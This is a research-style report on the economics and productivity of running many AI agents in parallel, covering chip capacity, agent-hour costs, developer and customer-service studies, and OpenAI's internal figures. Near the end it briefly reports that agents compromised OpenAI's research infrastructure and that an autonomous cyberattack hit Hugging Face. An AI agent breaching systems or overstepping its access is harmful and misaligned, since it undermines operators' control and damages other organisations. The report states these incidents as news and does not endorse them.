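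The measured 57.5 is close to the 50 in the middle row of the table. The match is partly luck, because the benchmark used a different model, reused caches and included pauses. Still, about 50 coding agents per chip is a reasonable working estimate for this generation of hardware.

Pauses raise the number a little, because an agent writes nothing while it waits for a tool. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* gives a median wait of about one second. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* gives a median output of about 150 tokens per turn, which takes 4.3 seconds to write at 35 tokens a second. With a one-second pause after each turn, the same chips can serve about 23% more agents. If each pause lasted a minute, the chips could generate enough tokens for 15 times as many agents as with no pauses, but every waiting agent would still need its cache kept in fast memory or somewhere the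 chips could quickly reload it from. Tool results also lengthen the conversation, which lowers the number.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models.

Those agents are not equivalent to the same number of employees. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day and tried to convert them into human work. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day amounts to about 240,000 tokens, and GPT-5's output would equal the thinking of 80 million people. But GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. The combined estimate was 7 million, with a range from 400,000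 to about 300 million, and it covered only the tasks that GPT-5 could do.

### More agents or faster agents

A provider can also run small batches, which gives each agent its tokens sooner but greatly reduces each chip's total output. In an example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second per user cuts the output of each chip from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. Each agent is ten times faster, but the chip produces about 30 times less and so serves about 300 times fewer agents.

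Running one fast agent instead of 300 slow ones is inefficient for a list of independent tasks, because the slow agents finish 300 tasks in the time the fast one finishes ten. The fast agent makes more sense for work whose steps must be done in order. AI companies charge extra for "fast modes" because some customers have such work or don't want to wait.

Spreading one model over more chips raises its speed only up to a point. The chips have to exchange results several times in each of the model's layers, and Erdil assumes each hop between chips takes about a microsecond. Adding chips leaves each one with less data to read but requires more hops, so beyond a certain number, extra chips slow the model down.

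Better software can raise the limit. TileRT, a program that removes much of the idle time between calculations, ran GLM-5, a model with 744 billion weights, at 494 tokens a second on short prompts. It needed an eight-chip B200 server and served one user at a time. Newer chips also help. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput*, NVIDIA reports up to about 280 tokens a second per user for its Vera Rubin system, compared with less than 180 for the generation that includes the GB300.

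Forecasts of very fast AI workforces depend heavily on this trade-off. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking at 500 words a second. That speed is about 670 tokens a second, so a million copies would need 670 million tokens a second. The chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce far more in total, 20 billion tokens a second with short prompts, but the speed of each copy is harder to achieve. At TileRT's one user per eight chips, a million copies would occupy eight million chips and still run more slowly than the forecast requires. The forecast therefore depends on its assumption that algorithms will first become much more efficient.

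Providers can also increase total output by making agents wait longer for a reply to begin. Quilici and colleagues describe a scheduling change that raised output by 141% while increasing the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. At 35 tokens a second, a typical 444-token reply takes only 13 seconds to write, so an agent that counts as running spends most of its time in a queue.

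### What agents need besides the model

AI chips run the model, but the agent's tools mostly run on ordinary processors. Each coding agent needs its own copy of the program, a place to run it and enough memory for the tests. If too many agents share the test machines, adding AI chips won't help.

Published figures for agents per chip leave out most of the other equipment that agents need. NVIDIA's figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt counts only the power drawn by the AI chips and their memory, not by ordinary processors, networking or cooling. Artificial Analysis simulated tool calls as fixed delays, so its results can't show a shortage of test machines. Demand for the omitted equipment is rising. Wccftech's *Agentic AI Pushes CPUs to Pack 400 GB of Memory* reports that ordinary server processors for AI will use up to 400 gigabytes of memory each, adding to a memory shortage that AI chips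 had already caused.

Agents doing AI research also need chips for their experiments. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, gave each agent in one test continuous use of 32 H100 chips to look for faster ways to train a small language model. Experiments made up around 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. By comparison, a single GB300 can run the model for more than 50 agents. METR thinks its agents used the chips inefficiently, but even a tenth as many would be far more than it takes to run an agent.

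### What an agent-hour costs

An agent that writes 35 tokens a second without a break produces about a million tokens in an eight-hour agent-workday. At Moonshot's price of $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, that output costs about $4, but the input costs more in total. Epoch AI calculates that $300, the daily token allowance that some Apple engineers reportedly have, buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6 or 5 million from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, including the cost of the input. An agent-workday therefore costs about $12 with Kimi and $60 with Opus, or $1.50 and $7.50 an hour.

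These prices assume 25 tokens of input for each token of output and a discount on the 80% of input that is already in the cache. The median request in the Claude Code recordings had 320 tokens of input per token of output, so long sessions can cost much more. Running the chips may cost much less than these prices. If a GB300 cost $10 an hour to run, each of the 57 agents sharing it would cost about 17 cents an hour.

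Epoch AI puts an hour of a software engineer's time at $50 to $100, and METR uses $150 an hour for an AI researcher. At those rates, an hour of Opus costs 5% to 15% as much as an hour of skilled work. Epoch AI found a similar gap in cost per task in 2025, when GPT-5 could do some hour-long programming jobs for $1 to $10.

But the price of a finished task also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If half the attempts fail, the cost per success doubles. Supervision can add even more. An engineer paid $100 an hour who spends six minutes checking a result adds $10, more than the agent cost. A low hourly cost also doesn't make an agent a substitute for an employee. In a November 2026 test reported in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met the institute's standard for an employee on tasks from its own work.

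### METR's expenditure horizon

A better comparison would give people and agents the same budget and see who achieves more. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure of this kind, the "expenditure horizon". Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets but run out of useful ideas sooner. The horizon is the budget at which the two achieve the same improvement, and beyond which people are the better buy.

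METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. To estimate how much work this took, METR interviewed two leading contestants, who had spent about 140 hours on six improvements with a combined gain of 9.8%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every other improvement, and corrected the result upward because the model had underestimated the two contestants' hours. METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

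It then had six models work alone on the contest's record code from March 2026, with budgets of up to $10,000 and five days. Afterwards it ran each apparent improvement at least 40 more times, because training times vary by chance. The gains of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, turned out to be noise, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. At the estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4%.

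METR argues that running a good agent many times, with each run kept below the agent's horizon, won't work if agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. The first run finds the ones within reach and leaves little for later runs. On this problem, then, the number of agents a company can afford is a poor guide to how much progress it will make.

The dollar figures are less certain than the pattern. If a 1% gain costs people $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The comparison also includes the cost of experiments for agents but only the cost of labor for people. METR justifies this by noting that the two contestants each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records. It also expects that cheaper experiments would not change the horizons dramatically, because the agents' progress had mostly leveled off.

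The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs." But the starting code already contained some improvements made by AI, which left less for the agents to find. METR did not test people and agents working together, which is how most researchers use agents, and newer models have overtaken the ones it tested.

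### How scarce is capacity?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens processed by Google and other providers was growing about tenfold a year. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of the growth in tokens comes from small models. Even so, Anthropic had already reduced its customers' usage limits at peak hours and rewarded them for working at other times.

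Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in mid-November 2026, according to Epoch AI. It also reported that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Manufacturers can't expand quickly because the parts for AI chips are scarce too. The four largest chip designers took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*.

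A single company can increase its computing power faster than the world total if it outbids other buyers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading laboratories, and that Anthropic and OpenAI could take a larger share of it within a few years.

Cheaper tokens only partly ease the pressure on computing power. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Smaller models come to match older large ones, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* adds that newer models can also reach the same result in fewer steps. The cost of doing the same task therefore falls quickly.

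People now give AI larger tasks, though. An average request on OpenRouter, which gives access to many models, has about 6,000 tokens of input. The recorded Claude Code sessions contain at least 20 requests each, typically with more than 140,000 tokens per request, so one session can involve several hundred times as much input as an average OpenRouter request. Caching makes most of that input cheap, and a session accomplishes far more than a single answer, but a tenfold fall in price does not make up for the extra input.

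If demand keeps growing faster than supply, Epoch AI expects the price of the largest models to rise while everyday users move to smaller ones. Coding and other valuable work could still justify the higher price. A company that wants thousands of agents might then have to choose between running them all on a weaker model and running fewer on the best one.

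## What happens when ordinary companies put parallel agents to work?

Most developers at ordinary companies still run only one or two coding agents at a time. Software teams that use AI heavily finish about a third more tasks than before, but reviewing their code takes much longer. Customer service suits parallel work better, since one conversation rarely depends on another. AI systems handle millions of these conversations, but most companies have not cut staff as a result.

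### How many agents developers run

Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work, has published one of the few counts of agents in ordinary companies. Its study, *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, covers 30 days of Claude Code activity records, with about 19 million rows and more than seven million active minutes. The researchers counted how many sessions each person had active in the same interval, then grouped people by their highest count that month.

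About 84% of people never ran more than two agents at once, 11.4% peaked at three and 4.7% at four or more. These peaks overstate how common parallel work was, because a peak may last only a few minutes. People had several agents active in 6.1% of all active time. People who had reached four or more spent over 80% of their time with one agent, 13.8% with two and 3.9% with at least four. They averaged roughly 1.3 agents.

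The pattern was similar at the company level. Only 2.5% of companies qualified as running a "fleet", meaning their typical user peaked at more than six agents, and even at those companies people had several agents active just 14% of the time. Fleet companies did have about ten times as much activity outside working hours as the least advanced group. Jellyfish suggests some of their agents may have been running unattended, but engineers working late would produce the same data.

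Jellyfish suspects that attention is the limit, which would fit the earlier evidence on fan-out. Olga Kundzich, technology chief at the software company Moderne, gave a similar estimate in LeadDev's *The rise of coding with parallel agents* (2025): "A developer can manage a couple of parallel sessions at most."

The Jellyfish study could not detect subagents, however, so its figures show how many agents people start themselves and may greatly understate how many are running. METR (2026) counted subagents in the Claude Code transcripts of seven of its own technical staff. Including them raised the heaviest user's average from 2.32 agents to 2.74 and added at most 0.12 for anyone else. If other companies resembled METR in January 2026, Jellyfish's figures are only slightly too low, but seven people at a research organization are weak evidence that they did. The Jellyfish data also covered only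 one product, so a developer who ran one agent in each of Codex and Claude Code would appear to have one agent.

Jellyfish describes people who run several agents as more productive per hour, but its data compare regular users with people who barely opened the program. In the group that reached four or more agents, the median user was active for 32.5 hours over the month and made 69.5 commits (saved sets of code changes), with a median rate of 2.3 commits an hour. The median single-agent user was active for 0.7 hours and made no commits.

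Jellyfish's grouping method adds to the problem, because someone who uses a tool for 30 hours has many more chances to have four sessions open at once than someone who uses it for 42 minutes. Heavy users would therefore end up in the top group even if extra agents did nothing for their output. Enthusiasm, skill and a job that involves a lot of coding could also raise both the number of simultaneous sessions and output. A more informative study would compare the same person's work on days with one agent and days with several, or assign the number of agents at random.

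Agents' pull requests are open at the same time far more often than the agents themselves are running at the same time. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents in 2,807 public projects. Nearly 80% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request. But a pull request can stay open for days after the agent that wrote it has stopped, so high overlap can come from slow review as easily as from many agents at work.

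### What happens to a team's output

In its 2025 research on more than 10,000 developers, Faros, which also sells engineering analytics, found that those on teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, but reviews took 91% longer. Faros found no improvement at the company level.

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), a larger follow-up edition, uses two years of records from 22,000 developers on more than 4,000 teams. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

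| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
|---|---|
| Tasks finished per developer | +33.7% |
| Large features finished per developer | +66.2% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Incidents (failures in live software) per month | +57.9% |
| Releases to customers per week, for the tenth of the data that records them | −11% |

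The rise in large features is the best sign that teams were getting more done, since a developer can't produce a large feature just by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The fall in releases is evidence against this, but few teams record releases.

Tasks also spent 225% longer in progress. By Little's law, a developer who finishes 1.34 times as many tasks, each taking 3.25 times as long, has about 4.3 times as many open at once. Developers touched only 17.7% more tasks a day, so most of the open ones would have been waiting. The 4.3 estimate is probably too high, because it combines averages from different teams, and Faros found only 26% more tasks that had gone untouched for a week. Still, both figures suggest that AI made it easier to start work than to finish it.

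Faros has changed its view of developers juggling more pull requests. Its *Lab vs. Reality*, which drew on the 2025 data, reported that developers on heavy-AI teams dealt with 47% more pull requests a day and presented this as a benefit of parallel work. The 2026 edition found a 67.4% rise in the same measure and called it "thrashing". The number of pull requests a person touches in a day is not much use as a measure of productivity, because a rise is consistent with either interpretation.

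These findings don't isolate the effect of running agents in parallel. Faros measured how many people used AI tools of any kind, and agents working without a human prompt opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests. The findings are more relevant to what happens when a team receives code faster than it can handle, regardless of how many agents wrote it.

Comparing each team with itself removes lasting differences between teams, but other things can change in two years, including staff, products and deadlines. Faros also reported only the measures with statistically significant correlations, so the ones that stayed flat are missing. One prominent figure, a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request, is hard to reconcile with the rest. If monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and each developer merged 16.2% more pull requests, the rise should have been about 36%, unless the teams shrank. A few teams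 that started with almost no incidents could produce such a high average.

Growth in merged pull requests was 98% in Faros's 2025 research and 16.2% in its later research, but Faros studied different companies each time, so the difference isn't evidence of a decline. Faros thinks reviewers have become the bottleneck. Faros and Jellyfish both sell products meant to reveal and control such problems, so they have a commercial reason to find that companies can't see what their agents are doing.

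### Timing one task when several are running

Randomized trials avoid many of these problems. The best-known one tested the tools of early 2025, which were much weaker than today's. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers who worked on large projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

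That gap is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed, but the slowdown itself did not recur in a second trial, which METR (2026) started in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the original developers an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

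METR considers even these results unreliable, chiefly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks that AI would have sped up most, and METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions that deliberately favored AI, and estimated a speedup of 20%.

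Studies that measure how long each task takes can also miss the benefit of running several agents. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends ten minutes giving instructions, the agent works for 40 minutes, and the developer spends ten minutes checking the result. The task still takes an hour from start to finish, but the developer is free for 40 of those minutes and can direct two more agents on a staggered schedule. Together they finish three tasks an hour instead of one.

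A study that counts only the developer's own time would record 20 minutes per task and find the threefold gain. But it would find the same gain if the developer ran one agent and spent the other 40 minutes waiting, even though output would not have risen. Neither way of timing a single task measures how many tasks a person finishes in a day.

The developers in METR's trials reported their own times, and some in the second trial found this difficult because they had worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. In the example, the result depends heavily on whether such a developer records 20 minutes or an hour. If AI was forbidden on the other task, that task's recorded time might also include interruptions to check on the agent, which would distort both sides of the comparison.

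The problem probably had little effect on the 2025 result. Participants in that trial could also work on several tasks at once, but in the screen recordings they spent only about 4% of their time waiting for AI, so the tools of that period left them little idle time to use for other tasks.

METR's transcript study divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted a window once if the person had typed anything to an agent during it, so that overlapping sessions would not be counted twice. A language model then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. Across 5,305 transcripts from January 2026, that estimate ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the person's counted time for the seven staff members.

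The person who ran the most agents also had the highest ratio, 11.6. This person wrote detailed plans so that agents could work alone for one to three hours, and used Claude Code for 11.3 hours on an average active day. The colleague who ran the fewest agents had a ratio of 2.1. The first person's ratio was 5.5 times as high, with only 2.2 times as many agents. The number of agents alone can't easily explain a gap that large, and better planning or more suitable tasks probably account for some of it.

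METR treats the ratios as soft upper limits on how much more productive its staff became. The model's time estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of people's estimates, and usually too high. The ratios also cover only the part of the day spent with Claude Code. In METR's example, someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings is 2.5 times as productive over the whole day.

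### Customer service: many separate tasks

Agents that handle customer conversations in parallel avoid most of the difficulties of parallel coding. One customer's refund doesn't conflict with another's, and a company can answer a thousand people without merging the agents' work. Customers also bring their own tasks, so employees don't have to think of work for the agents.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, became the best-known example in 2024. According to Fortune (2024), its assistant, built with OpenAI's technology, was handling two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Conversations lasted two minutes on average instead of 11, and 25% fewer customers had to ask again. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month.

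By Little's law, Klarna's assistant had only about 106 of its two-minute conversations in progress at once on average, although busy hours would need more. At the same volume, 11-minute conversations would raise the average to nearly 590. Much of the assistant's capacity therefore came from its speed, not just from running many copies.

Klarna compared the assistant's output to the work of 700 full-time employees. To handle 2.3 million conversations in a month of 21 workdays, each employee would need to handle about 156 a day. At 11 minutes each, that is almost 29 hours of conversation in an eight-hour shift, which is possible only by handling three or four chats at once. People in this job do work that way, so the usual assumption that a person does one thing at a time exaggerates AI's advantage here.

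CXM (2025) reported that by November 2025 Klarna was claiming its AI did the work of 853 full-time employees and had saved about $60 million. Computer Weekly adds that the company's total workforce had shrunk from about 5,500 to below 3,000 as AI took over the work of people who left. Miller (2026), in *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges*, gives a more recent figure of about 1.3 million inquiries a month, which is hard to reconcile with 2.3 million in the first month and the claim that the AI does the work of a growing number of employees.

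Klarna says that customers are as satisfied with its AI assistant as with people. But an analyst told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained that the assistant gave generic answers and could not handle complicated questions. In mid-2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that people would serve its VIP customers while AI took the easy questions. Klarna has kept the AI, but according to Sacra it has since recruited some of its own customers to log in and answer questions when demand rises.

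Klarna's claims are about conversations handled, not problems solved. A trial at Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba, measured both more carefully. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 647 service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned some workers to supervise an AI agent on standardized problems while handling all other chats themselves. The rest handled all their chats themselves.

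The standardized chats became about 15% shorter with the agent. There was no statistically significant increase in customers coming back about the same problem, but customers rated these chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The agent resolved 35% of its chats without a person. The next table compares each group with similar chats that people handled from the start. It shows changes in duration as percentages, converted from the paper's differences in logarithms.

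| What happened in the chat | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No significant change | −0.86 |
| Software sent a technical problem to a worker | 44.1% | 21% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
| A worker chose to step in | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3.2 points fewer (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
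| Software sent a frustrated customer to a worker | 8.6% | 50% longer | 6.0 points more | −0.93 |

When the agent finished a chat alone, it seems to have solved problems about as often as people did, but customers liked it much less. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how it communicated. Workers who took over chats from the agent had the most trouble winning back frustrated customers. These chats had usually gone wrong before the worker took over, and workers put less effort into them than into technical problems.

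Workers handled about three chats at once with or without the agent, but with it they could give more attention to the chats that needed a person. Those chats became slightly shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points. Across the operation, the average chat became just 3% shorter, because the standardized problems made up only 5.8% of the total.

The agent in this trial is more than two years old, and people supervised all of its chats, so newer systems may resolve much more. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Work AI Handed Back* that IBM's human resources agent answers 94% of queries. But people whose queries are answered may still have the same problem. At Taobao, 43% of all chats, most of them handled by people, led to another contact about the same issue within a week.

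Job cuts have been modest so far. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, 21% of 275 service leaders said they had reduced their human staff because of AI, by an average of 16.7% (Gibson 2026, *AI's effect on customer service headcount*). If all the organizations were the same size, that would amount to about 3.5% of their total workforce. Illingworth reports that 32% of managers in the United States had rehired for a role they had eliminated because of AI.

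Customers' patience may limit automation even where the technology works. Tangermann's *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (2026) describes a poll of 1,001 American adults, paid for by Parloa, which sells AI customer service agents. More than half admitted trying to get around a chatbot, though about 85% said they would probably accept one that solved their problem nine times out of ten. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), from January 2027 businesses in California must try to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes or call back. A company that automates most of its conversations will still need people available for the rest.

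### Is the extra output worth anything?

Companies and researchers have counted commits, finished tasks, merged pull requests and closed conversations, but they know much less about the value of that work. Faros describes the business value as real because teams ship more features. Nielsen (2026), in *Ten takeaways from the AI Engineering Report 2026*, objects that nothing in the findings ties those features to customers' success.

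A merged pull request doesn't prove that anyone else wanted the work, because the person who proposed it is often the only one who approved it. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examined 2,019 pull requests on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, from developers who used Claude Code. The developers merged 95% of these themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The typical wait before merging was under half an hour.

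Hua also found that the quality of the model had little effect on how often pull requests were merged. In June 2026 a US export control directive made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, and most of its users switched to the weaker Opus 4.8. Hua compared 297 of them with 8,908 developers who never used Fable 5. Access to the better model raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Before, during and after the suspension, the developers opened about five pull requests a day.

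The better model may have made no difference to their work, but the measures could also have missed an improvement. More than 90% of their pull requests were already being merged, which left almost no room for that rate to rise, and a simple count doesn't measure how hard a change was to make or how well it was designed. Judging parallel agents by merged changes has the same problem, because an engineer with four agents could merge four times as many changes without anyone else finding them useful, or merge the same number and have each one do much more.

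METR found direct evidence that extra work done with AI can be worth less. In a small check of its transcript study, one staff member said that 3.5 of eight pull requests would not have existed without AI. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken by hand. Some were probably useful, but nobody had considered them worth the time they would have taken without AI. Parallel agents make such work more likely, because a person with idle agents has a reason to find them something to do.

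In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) therefore asked technical workers separately how much faster AI made them and how much more value they produced. METR warns that people struggle to answer such questions accurately, as its 2025 trial had shown for speed. Klarna's $60 million is closer to a measure of value, but it is the company's own estimate and covers only its costs. To learn what parallel agents are worth, a company could give them to randomly chosen teams and compare what customers buy, keep using or complain about a year later.

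## What do OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures show?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how their staff use AI agents to build new models. By October 2026, the average OpenAI researcher had agents running for a combined 46 hours a day. Those agents completed nearly half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from less than a quarter in March. It is harder to tell how much faster AI itself is improving as a result. An outside evaluation found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI, but it did not isolate the effect of running many agents at once.

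### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI has published two reports on the subject. In the first, from September 6, 2026, it reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday across its whole research organization in mid-August. Until June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. OpenAI published the second on November 18. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents averaged 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day in October, an elevenfold increase.

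These figures imply less parallel work than they seem to, because agents can run at night. One agent running nonstop accumulates three agent-workdays every 24 hours. One such agent per person would therefore produce roughly the August figure, and about two per person would produce the October figure.

More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Jellyfish found that only 4.7% of Claude Code users at ordinary companies reached four at any point in a month. The real gap is probably smaller, because OpenAI's counts include subagents, which Jellyfish could not detect.

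OpenAI also reports how much its researchers' tokens would cost at API prices, which outside developers pay to use its models. The median researcher used more than $600 worth a day in mid-August and about $2,400 in October. Willison (2026) considered the chart of these costs the best illustration of how coding agents took off at OpenAI in 2026. But use varied widely between researchers. In August, the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth a day, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports daily bills of up to $23,000.

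Median spending quadrupled between mid-August and October, while average running time rose by only about 80%. Dividing $2,400 by 5.7 agent-workdays gives roughly $420 per agent-workday, seven times the $60 estimated earlier for an agent using Claude Opus 4.7. The calculation is rough because it combines a median with an average, but it suggests each hour of running time became more expensive. Longer conversations or more expensive models could explain the increase, and neither would mean the agents achieved more.

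At METR's rate of $150 an hour, a researcher's eight-hour day costs $1,200. At list prices, the median researcher's agents therefore cost as much as two additional researchers. The comparison is more favorable for OpenAI, because it pays only what it costs to run the chips and its researchers probably earn much more than $150 an hour. An outside company paying list prices would need the agents to finish a great deal of work to justify the expense.

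OpenAI calls everyone in its research organization a "researcher," including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so much of the growth in agent use may have come from engineering and support work.

### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI's success rates are more informative than running time because they measure how often the agents finished the work. From March to October, the share of tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

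Doubling the success rate is better than doubling the number of agents because it produces the same output with fewer failures for people to find and repair. At a success rate of 23%, four agents with one task each finish about one task and fail at about three, while two agents at 46% finish about one and fail at about one.

Longer tasks still often need human attention. In its September report, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. A researcher running four such tasks at once should expect to be interrupted, so the limits on fan-out apply at OpenAI too.

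The success rates are estimates. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI system judge the results of a random 2% sample of conversations from January through July. OpenAI excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. If agents succeeded less often in those cases than in the rest, the true rate was lower than the estimate.

The Rundown AI notes that researchers also changed the kinds of tasks they delegated. An agent's success rate will rise as its user learns which tasks it handles well, even if the model stays the same. But OpenAI found that people were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. The overall effect is unclear.

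OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, the agents still failed to complete most four-to-eight-hour tasks by themselves. This is consistent with the announcement, because an intern can have help and a system that can do a task won't necessarily succeed every time.

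Agents are much better at some parts of research than others. Udinmwen reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Suppose a project consists of equal amounts of both kinds of work. If agents take over the share they can do and their failures take up nobody's time, people still have to do 48% of the original work, and 78% of what remains is inference coding. The project can then go only about twice as fast, however many agents of the same quality are added.

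OpenAI's agents very probably finish many more tasks a day than they did in the spring, because their running time has increased elevenfold and their success rate has doubled. They don't necessarily finish 22 times as many, because they may spend the extra hours on longer tasks, repeated attempts or waiting for tools.

### Why more agents don't mean proportionally more experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training or running models, so the number of experiments might be a better guide to progress than the number of tokens. In August 2026, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025. OpenAI's measures of tokens and experiments cover different people and periods, so much faster growth in tokens would not show that most of them were wasted.

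| Measure | Figure | Period | Who or what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent running time | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Mid-August 2026 | The whole research organization |
| Agent running time | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day | October 2026 | The average researcher |
| Tokens at API prices | More than $600 a day, rising to $2,400 | Mid-August to October 2026 | The median researcher |
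| Unassisted success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23%, rising to 46% | March to October 2026 | Tasks given to agents |
| Experiments per person | Highest on record | August 2026, with records from January 2025 | People who run experiments |

A project manager's agents add to the running time, but the manager may never run an experiment and so may not appear in the last row. If agents make experiments easier, more people will try them, and those newcomers may run only a few each, so the number of experiments per person could fall while the total rises.

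Agents also do a lot of work that does not lead directly to more experiments. OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August, all the categories had grown, and technical help and monitoring runs had grown notably. For example, an agent that watches a training run overnight may keep it from failing without increasing the number of experiments.

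High-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens. Token share is weak evidence of how much agents influence research decisions, because a one-sentence recommendation to abandon an idea can save months of work.

The number of experiments also depends on computing power, and OpenAI's computing power has grown significantly since 2025. If agents prepared ten times as many experiments without more chips, most would wait in a queue. OpenAI could separate the effect of agents from that of extra chips by publishing the number and size of experiments per unit of computing power.

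Events that summer show that the number of experiments a company runs may be a poor measure of progress on its best model. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a training service, then restored the service with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a method of training models on feedback about their attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune (2026) reports that some training stopped in response to an autonomous cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face.

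On August 7, early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities led to further restrictions. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. Work on other models used about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total barely changed.

August was therefore a record month for experiments per person, and agents ran for three times as long as people worked, even though OpenAI had sharply restricted research on its newest models. Chips and researchers had moved to other projects. Some of those projects may have been valuable, but the number of experiments doesn't show whether they were.

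### What OpenAI's researchers say about agents

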